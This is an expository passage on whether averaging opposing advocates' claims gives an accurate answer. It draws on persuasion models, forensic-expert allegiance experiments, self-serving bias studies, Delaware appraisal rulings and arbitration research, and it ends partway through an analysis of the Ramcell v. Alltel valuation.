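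Gentzkow and Kamenica prove that competition is certain to leave the listener no less informed than collusion would, regardless of what the speakers want, only under a demanding condition. Each speaker must be able to bring the listener to any better-informed state that the speakers could reach together, whatever the others reveal. If all the speakers can also run exactly the same studies and their interests are completely opposed, they reveal as much as possible, because revealing any hidden fact would help one of them.

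Two advocates with very unequal resources don't meet this condition. If a large company can afford twenty trials and its critics can afford one, the company may never produce the evidence that only it could produce. The result also assumes that the advocates act at the same time and that nobody can hide the evidence among useless material. If they take turns, each may keep quiet for fear of what the other would reveal in reply.

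### Choosing between two options

Many listeners only have to choose between two options, such as approving or rejecting a project, and don't need an exact number. *Competition in Signaling* (Vaccari, 2021) studies two opposed advocates who both know the truth and pay more for bigger lies, as in Fluet and Gabuthy's model. But here the listener sometimes makes the wrong choice.

Suppose a council should approve a bridge if its benefits exceed its costs. The builder wants it approved unless it would lose more than $100 million, and an opponent wants it rejected unless it would gain more than $100 million. Vaccari proves that somebody must lie in any equilibrium. If both were always honest and the council trusted them, the builder could get a slightly harmful bridge approved with a small lie.

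In some equilibria the council still always chooses correctly, but it has to think in an implausible way. In one of them, the builder exaggerates the value of every moderately good bridge so much that he would never do the same for a bad one. To stop him from saving money by telling the truth, the council has to distrust modest claims. If both advocates said that the bridge would gain $20 million, the council would have to conclude that it would probably lose money. These equilibria also disappear if there is any chance that the council mishears a claim.

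Vaccari finds a more robust equilibrium in which each advocate unpredictably tells the truth or exaggerates by a varying amount. If the two have the same costs and equally strong but opposite interests, and the council has no reason to think the bridge is more likely to be good than bad, the council should side with whichever advocate makes the more extreme claim. This is the same as splitting the difference. If the builder claims a gain of 60 and the opponent claims a loss of 40, the midpoint is a gain of 10, so the council approves.

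The midpoint can be the best available guide and still be unreliable. Suppose a lie of d million dollars costs either advocate 0.01 × d², the builder gains 100 plus the bridge's true value if the council approves it, and the opponent gains 100 minus the true value if the council rejects it. If the true value is a gain of $10 million, Vaccari's formulas imply that the builder tells the truth 4 per cent of the time and otherwise claims a gain of up to $85 million. The opponent tells the truth 49 per cent of the time and otherwise claims a loss of $10 million to $85 million. The council wrongly rejects the bridge about 29 per cent of the time. The error rate falls to about 14 per cent if the true gain is $20 million and about 4 per cent if it is $30 million. Above $39 million, the lie the opponent would need to win costs more than winning is worth, so both advocates are always honest. Opposed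 advocates are least reliable when the two options are almost equally good, which is also when a mistake costs the council least.

Sanesi and Vaccari (2026), in *A Case for Competition in Information Provision*, point out that a sufficiently sceptical listener can get almost the whole truth from a single biased speaker, and may do worse with two opposing ones. But under the assumptions they find most reasonable about how listeners interpret unexpected claims, adding an opponent helps if he is a mirror image of the first speaker. More generally, it helps if the opponent has enough to lose by lying, because he can then challenge the first speaker's lies without telling many of his own.

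In 1998 the economist Hyun Song Shin compared a judge who hears two advocates with a judge who investigates alone, and found that hearing the advocates was always better if nobody could lie. He suspected that the ban on lying mattered, and Vaccari confirms that it does. When advocates can lie, a judge who investigates alone and is likely enough to find sufficiently precise evidence makes better decisions than one who relies on two perfectly informed advocates.

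### Where the missing information comes from

In *Bayesian explanations for persuasion*, Little asks why anyone should listen to someone they know is trying to persuade them. Among the reasons are that some messages are harder to send if they are false, that the listener can verify others, and that speakers care about their reputations. A listener can also use each of these to judge how far to correct a claim.

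Advocates' incentives are the easiest thing to find out about, and they show which way each advocate leans and sometimes roughly how strongly. In Fluet and Gabuthy's model, an advocate who earned twice as much from each unit of the award would exaggerate twice as much. So if the costs of exaggerating are similar but the seller's agent is on commission and the buyer's agent is on a flat fee, the midpoint is probably too high. Statements that go against the speaker's interest are also more credible. For example, the wife's low valuation in the Mickow divorce was unlikely to be an exaggeration, though the judge still found it too low.

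Knowing which way the advocates lean also gives the listener a range. If the seller would never understate the value and the buyer would never overstate it, the true value lies between their claims. A range is less precise than a single estimate, but it may be enough. If the buyer's appraiser says a house is worth $320,000 and the seller's says $400,000, someone deciding whether to pay $300,000 doesn't need a better estimate.

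A listener who can't check a whole claim may be able to check part of it. Suppose a contractor claims $90,000, made up of $30,000 for materials and $60,000 for labour, and the receipts show the materials cost $24,000. He overstated the materials by 25 per cent, and if he did the same with labour, the correct total is $72,000. But he probably knew that receipts existed for the materials and none for the labour, so he may have exaggerated the labour more. That makes $72,000 more likely to be too high than too low. The check is more informative if the listener picks the item at random after the contractor has submitted the claim. If the contractor expects such a check, exaggerating also becomes riskier for him.

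A disinterested third source can help even if it is not very accurate. Suppose an estimator's figures are typically wrong by 40 but aren't biased in either direction. She would be unreliable in any one dispute, but over a hundred disputes her errors mostly cancel, so the average difference between her figures and those of the seller's appraiser shows how much he exaggerates. If his own random errors are typically 30, the listener can measure his bias to within about 5. A listener can never get this information from two opposed advocates alone, however many disputes they take part in.

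A listener can also use advocates' past accuracy to correct for exaggeration, if the truth eventually comes out. Suppose a listener has nine earlier valuations by a seller's appraiser and nine by a buyer's appraiser, all for houses that later sold on the open market. The seller's appraiser was $60,000 too high on average, with a typical scatter of $30,000 around that average. The buyer's appraiser was $10,000 too low, with a typical scatter of $15,000. They now value another house at $480,000 and $385,000, respectively.

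1. The midpoint of the raw claims is $432,500.
2. Subtracting $60,000 from the seller's figure and adding $10,000 to the buyer's gives $420,000 and $395,000. These still differ because each appraiser also makes random errors.
3. The midpoint of the corrected figures is $407,500.
4. The buyer's appraiser has half the scatter, so his figure should get four times the weight. That gives an estimate of $400,000.

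If the appraisers behave as they did before, the raw midpoint is typically wrong by about $30,000, the corrected midpoint by about $18,000, and the weighted estimate by about $14,000. The last two figures allow for the error in estimating each bias from only nine cases. Most of the improvement comes from removing the bias, which takes only one addition and one subtraction. If the records show that an appraiser exaggerates more on expensive houses, as one who adds 15 per cent to everything will, the listener should correct by a percentage instead of a fixed amount.

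The appraisers may change their behaviour once they know about the correction. If the listener always deducts an appraiser's average error over the last nine cases, an appraiser who adds an extra $9,000 to one valuation has $1,000 more deducted from each of the next nine. The extra exaggeration therefore gains nothing overall for an appraiser who expects to keep working for sellers, but it can still benefit one who is about to retire or whom the listener will never see again.

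An advocate can also build a good record in order to exploit it later. Valsecchi describes a 1985 model by Sobel in which the listener doesn't know whether an expert is a friend or an enemy, but learns after each piece of advice whether it was true. Even an enemy then has reason to be honest for a while to build trust. A clean record on small disputes therefore deserves less weight if much more money is at stake than in any of the earlier cases.

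## How much advocates exaggerate, and whether both sides do so equally

The midpoint of two opposed claims is correct only if both advocates exaggerate by the same amount. Researchers can show fairly easily that advocates exaggerate by giving both sides the same evidence and measuring the gap between their answers. Most studies measure only this gap, but showing that both sides exaggerate equally also requires an estimate from someone with no stake in the answer.

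### The same files, scored for opposite sides

Each side in an American trial usually hires its own expert witnesses. Psychologists call experts' tendency to lean toward the side that hired them *adversarial allegiance*. Real trials can't show whether being hired changes an expert's opinion, because lawyers may pick experts who already agree with them. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues removed that possibility in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* by assigning experts to sides at random.

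Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* describes an experiment in which researchers offered forensic psychologists and psychiatrists free training in two standard tools for judging how dangerous an offender is. The Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, or PCL-R, leaves a lot to the evaluator's judgment, and the Static-99 leaves less. Three weeks later, 108 of the experts came back to score case files for $100 each. A lawyer told half of them that he worked for the prosecution and the other half that he worked for the defence, and gave each group a 15-minute talk from that side's point of view. There was no real case, and everyone scored the same three offenders, whose files came from old cases. Only four people guessed that the case was made up.

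The experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave all three offenders higher PCL-R scores than those who thought they were working for the defence, by about three points on average. A score of 30 or more usually marks an offender as dangerous. Across the offenders and the two tools, the largest difference between the groups' averages was 0.85 within-group standard deviations (d = 0.85). If scores follow a bell curve, the average prosecution expert in that comparison gave a higher score than about 80 per cent of the defence experts.

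The researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as if they had met in court. In 29 per cent of the pairs, the prosecution expert's PCL-R score was more than six points higher. Ordinary scoring error would produce a gap that large, in that direction, less than 3 per cent of the time. Static-99 scores showed the same pattern more weakly. The experts' experience, specialty and attitudes toward sex offenders made no difference.

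The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much each side exaggerated. If the defence experts were accurate and the prosecution experts added three points, the midpoint would be 1.5 points too high. If each side exaggerated by 1.5 points, the midpoint would be right. In both cases, the error is smaller than the disagreement among experts on the same side, which works out at roughly 3.5 points. Splitting the difference would therefore be reasonable for a judge who heard one of these experts from each side.

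Real cases last longer than a 15-minute talk, and lawyers choose their experts. Murrie and Boccaccini (2014), in *(Un)Reliability in Forensic Mental Health Evaluations*, report that opposing experts in actual sex-offender cases also tended to give scores that helped their own side. They also found large differences between individual evaluators on questions such as whether a defendant was sane or fit to stand trial, so real evaluations contain noise as well as bias.

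When the researchers sent the participants their scores, few thought the result applied to them. According to Pacific Standard, public-sector experts thought private practitioners were the vulnerable ones, older experts blamed younger ones, and newcomers blamed experienced experts.

### Where the effect is weaker

Later experiments suggest that experts exaggerate most when the evidence is open to interpretation. Palo Alto University's *Adversarial Allegiance May Be More Likely When Evidence Is Flawed* summarises a 2016 experiment by Bradley McAuliff and Jeana Arter, though its title reverses the finding. A hundred specialists in witness suggestibility reviewed a police interview with a five-year-old girl, the alleged victim of sexual abuse. Some saw a version full of suggestive questions and others a better one. Their planned testimony favoured the side that had approached them only if they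 had seen the better interview. McAuliff and Arter point out that most real interviews are neither very good nor very bad, so allegiance may be more common than people think.

Experts for both sides also paid more attention to the interview's weaknesses than to its strengths, which helped the defence. If they overdid this, averaging their opinions would not correct it. But their ratings of the child's accuracy and the interview's quality did not differ significantly depending on which side had approached them.

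Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, found a similar split between conclusions and reasons in Germany. They asked 159 psychologists and psychology students to assess a child's allegation of sexual abuse for the defence, the court, or the accessory prosecution, a party that joins the case alongside the public prosecutor. Ratings of the child's credibility didn't differ significantly, but participants working for the defence gave more weight to evidence against the child's statement than those working for the accessory prosecution. A structured method for comparing hypotheses against the evidence didn't help significantly.

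The lack of a difference in ratings is weak evidence that experts are neutral. More than half the participants were still students, they received vouchers worth only a few euros, and the study was too small to detect a slight effect reliably. Otzipka and Volbert also review an earlier experiment in which letters from opposing parties failed to produce allegiance, the tendency of experts to favor the side that hired them, and Canadian field studies that did find it in scores on the PCL-R, a psychopathy checklist. A listener who hears two similar ratings should still ask each expert what they left out.

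### Exaggeration that is sincere

Many advocates believe their own exaggerations. *Self-serving bias* is the tendency to judge a question in one's own favour while trying to be fair. In a 1954 study, Princeton and Dartmouth students watched a football game between their universities and counted the fouls. Each group counted fewer fouls by its own team than the other group counted for that team.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, recount that study and describe one of their own experiments, based on a legal dispute. One student plays the plaintiff, a motorcyclist suing a car driver for $100,000 after an accident, and another plays the defendant. Both read the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each predicts what a real judge awarded after reading the same material. The researchers rewarded accurate predictions, so students had nothing to gain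 by misstating what they expected. In earlier experiments of this kind, plaintiffs' predictions were on average almost twice as high as defendants'.

Autor (2006), in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, describes a version of the experiment in which some students learned their role before reading the evidence and others only after reading it and making their predictions. The researchers expected people to find it easier to read evidence in a biased way than to change an unbiased opinion they had already formed. Students who knew their role from the start were less likely to settle, and Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, got largely similar results when they repeated the experiment.

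In the 1997 experiment, 98 business students worked in pairs, one as plaintiff and one as defendant. The plaintiff's prediction of the judge's award exceeded the defendant's by $21,783 on average, a large gap given that the judge actually awarded $30,560. When the researchers first asked both students to list the weaknesses in their own case, the average gap was only $4,676. Only 4 per cent of these pairs failed to settle, compared with 35 per cent of the others. In earlier work, telling people about the bias had no effect. They expected the other side to have it and thought they were immune.

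Listing weaknesses may work less well outside the classroom. Stark and Milyavsky (2019) note in *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation* that researchers who tried it with practising lawyers in real cases could not reproduce the benefit. In their experiment with 468 law students, the exercise reduced bias in predictions of the court's decision but not in opinions about a fair settlement.

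Practising lawyers seem to be overconfident. In a 2010 study of 481 lawyers, 44 per cent did worse than they had predicted and 24 per cent did better, according to *The tail that wags the dog* in the trial lawyers' magazine Advocate. If their predictions were unbiased, the two shares should be closer together.

These studies mostly measure the gap between the two sides, but an older experiment that Babcock and colleagues describe allows a rough check on how much each side contributes to it. Researchers told people that someone had earned $25 for seven hours' work and asked what another person should get for ten hours. People who had worked the ten hours said $35.24 on average, and people who had worked the seven said $30.29. Equal hourly pay would be $35.71. By that standard, the ten-hour group was almost right, and the midpoint of $32.77 would underpay them. People could reasonably prefer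 another standard of fairness, but the example shows that two sincere sides can be biased by very different amounts.

### Share valuations in Delaware

In Delaware, shareholders who think the price in a takeover is too low can ask a court to decide what their shares were worth. The shareholders (the *petitioners*) hire an expert who usually argues for a high value, and the company (the *respondent*) hires one who usually argues for a low value. *Data Pinpoints Expert Valuation Differences In Del. Appraisals* (Cliff 2019) compared both experts' figures with the court's in 20 cases since 2006, all involving a publicly traded company bought by an outsider.

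The petitioners' expert was further from the court's figure than the respondent's expert in 19 of the 20 cases. The petitioners' median valuation was 50.1 per cent above the court's figure, while the respondents' was 8.8 per cent below it. Cliff also scored each ruling on a scale where 0 is the respondent's figure and 1 is the petitioners'. The median score was 0.13 and the average was 0.16, whereas splitting the difference would give 0.5.

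Suppose the court values a company at $100 million and the experts claim $150.1 million and $91.2 million, in line with the medians. The midpoint is about $121 million, 21 per cent above the court's figure. Using the geometric mean, which gives less weight to very high claims, doesn't solve the problem. Cliff's figures imply that the geometric mean of the two experts' valuations was typically about 25 per cent above the court's value, or about 17 per cent without one extreme case in which the petitioners' expert valued a share at $4.75 and the court valued it at $0.25.

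These figures treat the court's ruling as the truth, but judges don't always see their rulings that way. One Delaware opinion that Cliff quotes describes a company's value as "not a point on a line, but a range of reasonable values". The court and the respondents' experts also relied on some of the same evidence, especially the market price of the shares and the price the buyer paid. If those prices were too low, the court's valuation and the respondents' experts' estimates would both be too low, and those experts would look more accurate than they were.

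That error would have to be fairly large to make the two sides equal. With the median figures, both experts exaggerated by the same amount only if the true value was $121 million, in which case the court would have undervalued the company by about 17 per cent. A court could make a mistake that large, but courts would have to do so typically. In a case about the computer maker Dell, the Delaware Supreme Court found it implausible that the company was worth 28 per cent more than its sale price, because other bidders had passed up the chance to offer more.

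There are other reasons for caution. Cliff had worked on teams that supported the respondents' experts in three Delaware cases, and his employer sells this kind of support. He left out buyouts by a company's own managers, where low prices may be more of a concern. His sample also includes only disputes that reached judgment. If companies tend to settle when the shareholders have a strong case, the remaining petitioners will look more extreme than petitioners in general. Still, 19 cases out of 20 is lopsided, and the midpoint would have been a poor estimate unless the court's own method was badly wrong.

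### What decides which side stretches more

A respondent's expert in Delaware can start from the market price. An expert who claims a value far below that price has to explain why investors were willing to pay more. The petitioners' expert usually has to argue that the market price is too low, and so depends more on predictions that nobody can check yet. In a case about the owner of the TV show *American Idol*, the petitioners' expert assumed the show would win a good new contract and keep its ratings, while the respondent's expert assumed its popularity would fade.

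Small changes in such assumptions have large effects. Valuers discount future profits, since money that arrives later is worth less. If an expert assumes that profits will grow by 3 per cent a year indefinitely, lowering the discount rate from 8 to 7.5 per cent raises the value of those profits by about 11 per cent. An expert can defend either rate, so choices like this let an advocate exaggerate without saying anything plainly false. This may also be why allegiance was stronger on the PCL-R than on the Static-99. In Fluet and Gabuthy's theory, too, the side that finds it easier to exaggerate does so more.

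The scale can also give one side more room to exaggerate. A valuation can't be more than 100 per cent too low, but it can be several times too high. Similarly, a damages award can't fall below zero but can be very large. Stark and Milyavsky cite a study of about 2,000 California civil trials in which Randall Kiser and colleagues counted how often each side rejected a settlement offer that was better than what it got at trial. Plaintiffs did so in 61 per cent of cases and defendants in 24 per cent. But the average mistake cost plaintiffs $43,100 and defendants $1,140,000, so averaged over all cases, defendants lost about ten times as much. Which side looks more overconfident therefore depends on whether one counts the mistakes or adds up their cost. Neither method measures bias exactly, since a defendant may sensibly risk a small chance of a very large award.

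Experience also matters, and its effect depends on the rule. From 1978 to 1995, New Jersey normally settled pay disputes with police officers and firefighters by final-offer arbitration. Ashenfelter and Dahl studied 896 of these cases in *Bargaining and the Role of Expert Agents*. Each side could hire an agent, usually a lawyer, to help prepare its offer and present its case.

| Who had an agent | Employer's offer won | Median gap between offers (percentage points) |
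|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 41% | 2.11 |
| Union only | 19% | 1.95 |
| Employer only | 71% | 1.59 |
| Both sides | 45% | 1.52 |

The offers were closer together when the employer had a professional agent, though one might expect agents to push them further apart. Most of this difference came from 1978 to 1981, when the gap was over 40 per cent larger if the employer had no agent. Whether the union had one made no significant difference in those years. After that, agents on either side had almost no effect on the gap.

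Ashenfelter and Dahl think employers had to learn how much agents mattered. Agents moved arbitrators toward their clients' position, by about the same amount for each side. Employers who hadn't yet realised this didn't adjust when the union brought an agent, so their offers were too low and usually lost. In Ashenfelter and Dahl's model, the arbitrator forms an opinion about the right pay rise and then chooses the nearer offer. If arbitrators behaved that way, the employer's offer was the more extreme one in about 80 per cent of cases where only the union had an agent. When both sides had agents, the figure was 55 per cent, close to an even split.

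Their earlier working paper, *Strategic Bargaining Behavior, Self-Serving Biases, and the Role of Expert Agents* (2005), gave a different explanation, that agents had moderated their clients' self-serving bias. On both accounts, the inexperienced side misjudged how far it could go. But parties with strong cases may have been more likely to hire agents, which would make agents look more effective than they were. The lesson also doesn't carry over to a listener who averages the two sides' claims, because a skilled agent would then have a reason to push the client toward a more extreme claim.

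The experts available to the two sides can also differ. Neal (2016), in *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, asked 206 American forensic psychologists in death-penalty jurisdictions whether they would evaluate defendants in capital cases, and for whom. About two thirds would work for any of the defence, the prosecution or the court, and a fifth would refuse all three. Another 9 per cent would work for the defence but not the prosecution, and some of these would also work for the court. Nobody would work for the prosecution but not the defence. The psychologists who refused only the prosecution were more opposed to the death penalty than those who would work for anyone.

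A defence lawyer in a capital case can therefore hire from a small group of committed experts, and prosecutors have no equivalent group. But the psychologists who refused all capital work were more opposed to the death penalty than those who accepted work from either side, so their absence leaves the remaining pool less opposed to it. Neal measured experts' willingness to take cases, not the opinions they gave in them, so the survey doesn't show which effect is larger.

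### Experts who understate

Some speakers have more to lose by claiming too much than too little. Keynyn Brysse, Naomi Oreskes and colleagues argued in 2013 that climate scientists, whom critics had often accused of alarmism, tend to err "on the side of least drama". They found that major scientific assessments had underestimated some important effects of global warming, and had overestimated such effects less often. They suggested that scientists value restraint and dispassion, and so are more cautious about more dramatic conclusions.

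They relied partly on selected cases, such as predictions about ozone loss over the Arctic and the possible collapse of the West Antarctic ice sheet. Such cases can show that scientists sometimes understate a danger, but are weaker evidence of how often this happens. The tendency may not extend to other fields, or to climate scientists who speak for campaign groups. People in other professions may face the opposite pressure. A safety inspector who would be blamed for a missed hazard, but not for a false alarm, has a reason to overstate the danger.

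Even hired experts sometimes claim less than they could. In one of the Delaware cases, about the technology company Aruba Networks, the respondent's expert gave a higher value than the court did. The other expert's value was also higher than the court's, so the midpoint was further from the court's value than the respondent's figure was.

A cautious expert and an opposing advocate can both be wrong in the same direction. Suppose the evidence supports a sea-level rise of 60 centimetres, a cautious scientist says 50, and a lobbyist who wants less regulation says 10. The midpoint is 30, which is 30 centimetres too low, while the scientist's estimate is only 10 too low. To bring the average up to 60, the scientist would have to claim 110.

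## Whether arbitrators and judges split the difference

Arbitrators have a reputation for splitting the difference between the two sides. *Beyond Baby-Splitting* (Colvin and Pike, 2013) cites a 1997 survey in which 49.7 per cent of chief lawyers at large American companies gave fear of compromise decisions as a reason for avoiding arbitration. If arbitrators do split the difference, advocates have an incentive to exaggerate.

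### Why some arbitrators may not compromise

Researchers have studied public-sector pay most closely. The law often forbids police officers and firefighters to strike, so when they and their employer can't agree on a contract, an arbitrator may set their pay. Suppose a union asks for a 10 per cent rise, the city offers 4, and everyone knows the arbitrator will award the midpoint, 7. If the union comes down to 8 during the talks, the award falls to 6. Every point either side concedes shifts the award half a point in the other's favour, so neither side concedes and the arbitrator has to decide. Critics call this the *chilling* of bargaining.

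Final-offer arbitration was meant to stop arbitrators from splitting the difference. Carl Stevens argued in 1966 that negotiators would concede more if the arbitrator had to choose one side's offer unchanged. Suppose the arbitrator privately thinks a rise of 6.5 per cent is right. If the union asks for 10 and the employer offers 4, he chooses 4, which is closer. If the union had asked for 8, he would have chosen 8. The midpoint of the two offers now determines which side wins instead of setting the award. The employer wins whenever the midpoint is above the arbitrator's own figure, so each side improves its chances by moving toward the other.

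This limits exaggeration without ending it. Suppose both sides expect the arbitrator's figure to be around 7, with a typical deviation of 2, and each cares only about the average award. If the union raises its offer slightly, it gains a little in the half of cases it wins. But the midpoint between the offers also rises, so the union loses some close cases it would have won, and its award in each of those falls by the whole gap between the offers. If the arbitrator's possible figures follow a bell curve, the gain and the loss balance when the gap is √(2π), or about 2.5, times the typical deviation. The best offers are therefore about 4.5 and 9.5. They would be closer together if the arbitrator were more predictable.

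*Final Offer Arbitration With Asymmetric Evidence* (Kim, Promi and colleagues, first issued as a Chapman University working paper) reports a laboratory test of this kind of theory, in which the arbitrator's view depended on the strength of each side's case. Participants generally responded to a stronger or weaker case as the theory predicts, but their offers were less aggressive than predicted. The offers came closer to the prediction when the arbitrator was more predictable. Participants made more aggressive offers the more the arbitrator leaned their way. A side with a strong case may therefore overreach, and the midpoint of the offers would then lean too far toward that side.

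### Offers placed around the expected award

In the example with offers of 4.5 and 9.5, the midpoint is 7, the figure both sides expect the arbitrator to have in mind. *Splitting-the-Difference in Interest Arbitration* (Farber, 1981) used the same idea to defend arbitrators who are free to award any amount. Suppose everybody in one town expects an award of about 6 per cent, because neighbouring towns recently paid that. The union asks for 8 and the city offers 4. In a poorer town everybody expects 3, and the offers are 5 and 1. An arbitrator who never looks at the offers awards 6 in the first town and 3 in the second. Anyone who compares the awards with the offers will conclude that he split the difference both times, but the parties had arranged their offers around the award they expected.

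Farber concedes that the popular view that arbitrators split the difference has some truth if the arbitrator is sensitive to the parties' demands. But pure splitting doesn't fit how these systems work. Bloom (1987), in *Arbitrator Behavior in Public Sector Wage Disputes*, points out that if arbitrators only averaged the offers, the offers would always be far apart and every dispute would reach arbitration. In practice, fewer than a third do, and the offers are typically no more than a few percentage points apart.

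On Farber's account, the midpoint of the two offers is a good estimate of the award because the parties set their offers around the arbitrator's own judgment of the facts. A bystander who knew nothing about police pay could average the offers and come close to the award. But if the arbitrator did the same, the parties would have no such judgment to anticipate, and they would make more and more extreme offers, like the two advocates in the high street example.

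For the midpoint to be right, the offers also have to be equally far from the expected award. *Risk and Information in Dispute Resolution* (Kong, Silveira and Tang, 2025) estimates that police and fire unions in New Jersey were more averse to risk than their employers. A side that fears losing outright makes a more moderate offer, so the arbitrator chooses it more often. If the expected award is 7, a cautious union might ask for 8.5 and a less cautious city offer 4.5, and the midpoint of 6.5 is too low. The union would also win more than half its cases, even if the arbitrator were neutral.

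### What arbitrators do when the offers change

*Arbitrator Decision Making* (Bazerman and Farber, 1983) explains that records of real disputes can't easily show whether offers influence awards, because the arbitrator sees facts that researchers don't, and those facts shape the offers too. So Bazerman and Farber invented 25 pay disputes and posted them to practising arbitrators, 59 of whom decided every case. Each case gave the inflation rate, pay rises elsewhere in the industry, local and national wages, the workers' present wage, the company's financial health and the two final offers. They varied the offers independently of the facts so that they could separate the effects of the two on the awards.

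In one case, workers at a broadcasting company earned $8.44 an hour, inflation was 11 per cent, and similar workers were getting rises of about 8 per cent. The company offered 1.4 per cent and the union wanted 13.2. The arbitrators awarded 7.9 per cent on average, a little above the midpoint of 7.3, but individual awards typically differed from that average by about 2 percentage points.

Across all 25 cases, the awards depended on both the facts and the offers, and the balance changed with the gap between the offers.

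| Gap between offers (percentage points) | Weight on the facts | Weight on the offers |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 24% | 76% |
| 4.0 | 49% | 51% |
| 6.8 (average) | 65% | 35% |
| 12.2 | 84% | 16% |

The arbitrators more or less ratified offers that were close together and relied on their own view when the offers were far apart. Once Bazerman and Farber allowed for this, they found no significant difference between the weights arbitrators gave to the union's offer and to management's.

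This pattern greatly reduces the reward for exaggerating. Suppose the facts support a rise of 6 per cent and management offers 5. By Bazerman and Farber's estimates, a union that asks for 10 gets 6.7 per cent, one that asks for 15 gets 6.9, and one that asks for 20 gets 6.7 again. If the arbitrator simply split the difference, the same three demands would bring 7.5, 10 and 12.5. Management can also respond. If it drops to 2 when the union asks for 15, the award falls below 6.7, so the union would have done better with the original offers of 5 and 10. (The paper gives this award as 5.1 per cent, but its formula gives 6.4.)

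In *The General Basis of Arbitrator Behavior* (Farber and Bazerman, 1984), 64 arbitrators decided the same cases under both kinds of arbitration. When they had to choose one offer, they generally chose the one closer to their own view of the right award, and that view was nearly the same under both systems.

When the arbitrators were free to award anything, however, 389 of their 1,522 awards exactly matched one side's offer, and only 196 were outside the range of the offers. The researchers had set the offers without regard to the facts, so sometimes both were too high or both were too low. Many arbitrators then awarded the nearer offer and went no further. They treated the two offers as the limits of a reasonable answer, which is a mistake if both advocates are wrong in the same direction.

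Bloom thought the invented cases were too artificial because some of the offers must have looked like misprints. He took four real police pay disputes from New Jersey. The arguments on each side never pointed to one exact figure, so he could change the offers without changing any of the facts or arguments. He sent different versions to arbitrators and received 55 decisions.

In two versions of the North Bergen dispute, the city offered nothing. When the union asked for 9 per cent, the average award was 4.3 per cent, and when it asked for 14, the average was 7.0. Those awards are almost exactly the midpoints, though only nine arbitrators decided these two versions. Over all four disputes, the award rose by 0.88 points for each point that the midpoint rose, which is not significantly different from one for one. After Bloom accounted for the offers, which town's facts the arbitrator had read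 made no significant difference to the award.

Yet only 8 of the 55 awards were exactly at the midpoint, and the arbitrators almost always cited the facts to justify their decisions. Bloom suggests that each arbitrator took the facts seriously but weighed them differently, so their awards looked randomly scattered around the midpoint. Splitting the difference would then describe the arbitrators as a group better than it would describe any one of them.

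He also warns that following the offers isn't necessarily lazy. The parties know their own dispute well, so an arbitrator who is good at reading offers might learn from them what settlement would work. But he doubts that anyone could tell whether a pair of offers was informative without looking at the facts. In his own experiment, he made up the differences between versions, so they contained no information, but the arbitrators followed them anyway.

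The two experiments may be more compatible than they look. Bazerman and Farber's offers often didn't fit the facts, and the arbitrators discounted them. Bloom chose offers that the same arguments could support, so arbitrators had less reason to reject any of them on the facts. Arbitrators may use the evidence to rule out implausible figures and the offers to choose a number from those that remain. Bloom didn't find that arbitrators relied less on the offers when they were further apart, but 55 decisions spread over 12 versions are too few to show that they didn't. No arbitrator in either experiment was deciding a real case.

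Later evidence comes from real cases in New Jersey, which in 1996 replaced final-offer arbitration with conventional arbitration as its default for police and firefighters because people thought the old system favoured unions. Kong and colleagues fitted a model to the earlier cases and used it to simulate how the later ones would have gone under the old rule. They found that conventional arbitration more than doubled the gap between the two sides' offers, and that offers under the old rule gave the arbitrator information more than twice as precise.

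Conventional awards nevertheless came closer to the ideal pay rise as New Jersey law defines it. The freedom to choose any figure outweighed the better information, which fits Fluet and Gabuthy's view that conventional arbitration is preferable when accuracy matters. Kong and colleagues can't observe the ideal pay rise directly, so this result depends on their model. If the result is right, critics were correct that conventional arbitration encourages exaggeration but wrong that this made the awards worse.

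Compromise is much rarer when the arbitrator first has to decide who is right. Colvin and Pike studied employment disputes that the American Arbitration Association handled in 2008, such as claims against a former employer. Under the standard procedures that employers write themselves, employees won 24.7 per cent of the cases they brought. Of 196 cases under these procedures, only 17 ended in an award of between 20 and 80 per cent of the claim. The most common result was no award, and the next most common was an award of more than 80 per cent. The arbitrator in such a case decides whether the employer broke the law or the contract, which is a yes-or-no question, before considering money.

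### A valuation taken apart

In the 20 Delaware share valuations described earlier, the judge's figure was usually much closer to the company's claim than to the shareholders'. A later Delaware case shows how a judge can reach such a result. Ramcell, Inc. owned about 155 shares in Jackson Cellular, a mobile phone company in Mississippi. In 2019 Alltel, a subsidiary of Verizon that already owned more than 90 per cent of Jackson, bought out the remaining shareholders for $2,963 a share, and Ramcell asked the court to value its shares.

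In *Ramcell, Inc. v. Alltel Corporation*, Alltel's expert, Joseph Thompson, valued each share at $5,690.92. Ramcell's expert, Armand Musey, gave a range of values up to $36,016. The midpoint of those two figures is $20,853. Fioravanti (2022) ruled that each share was worth $11,464.57.

On the scale that Cliff applied to those 20 rulings, where the midpoint scores 0.5, this ruling's *position score* is

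(11,464.57 − 5,690.92) / (36,016 − 5,690.92) = 0.19

Splitting the difference would have paid Ramcell about $3.2 million instead of $1.8 million. The score depends on which figure counts as Ramcell's claim, and is 0.38 if we use $21,047, the bottom of Musey's range.

The experts agreed on the method, which was to forecast the cash Jackson would generate and convert it into a present value. They disagreed about almost every input, so the judge had to consider the inputs one at a time.

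| Input | Thompson | Musey | Judge | Position score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual discount rate | 12.9% | 6.8% | 7.85% | 0.83 |
| Long-term growth rate | 2.00% | 2.77% | 2.20% | 0.26 |
| Revenue forecast | Based on Jackson's records | Based on Verizon's national results | 70% Thompson, 30% Musey | 0.30 |
| Additions for past spending and debt | None | $9,430 a share | None | 0 |

A score of 0 means the judge sided with Alltel, and 1 means he sided with Ramcell. The overall score of 0.19 doesn't show that Ramcell mostly won on one question and got nothing on another.

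Valuers use a higher discount rate for a riskier company, which lowers its value. Thompson treated Jackson as a small company on its own, while Musey gave it the same rate as Verizon. The judge accepted that Jackson depended on Verizon's brand and money, and used Verizon's figures for most of the calculation. But he raised the rate to reflect Jackson's small size, because it operated in only three counties. Thompson had added 5.22 percentage points for size and Musey had added none. The judge added 3.22, following an earlier case in which the court had accepted a similar reduction.

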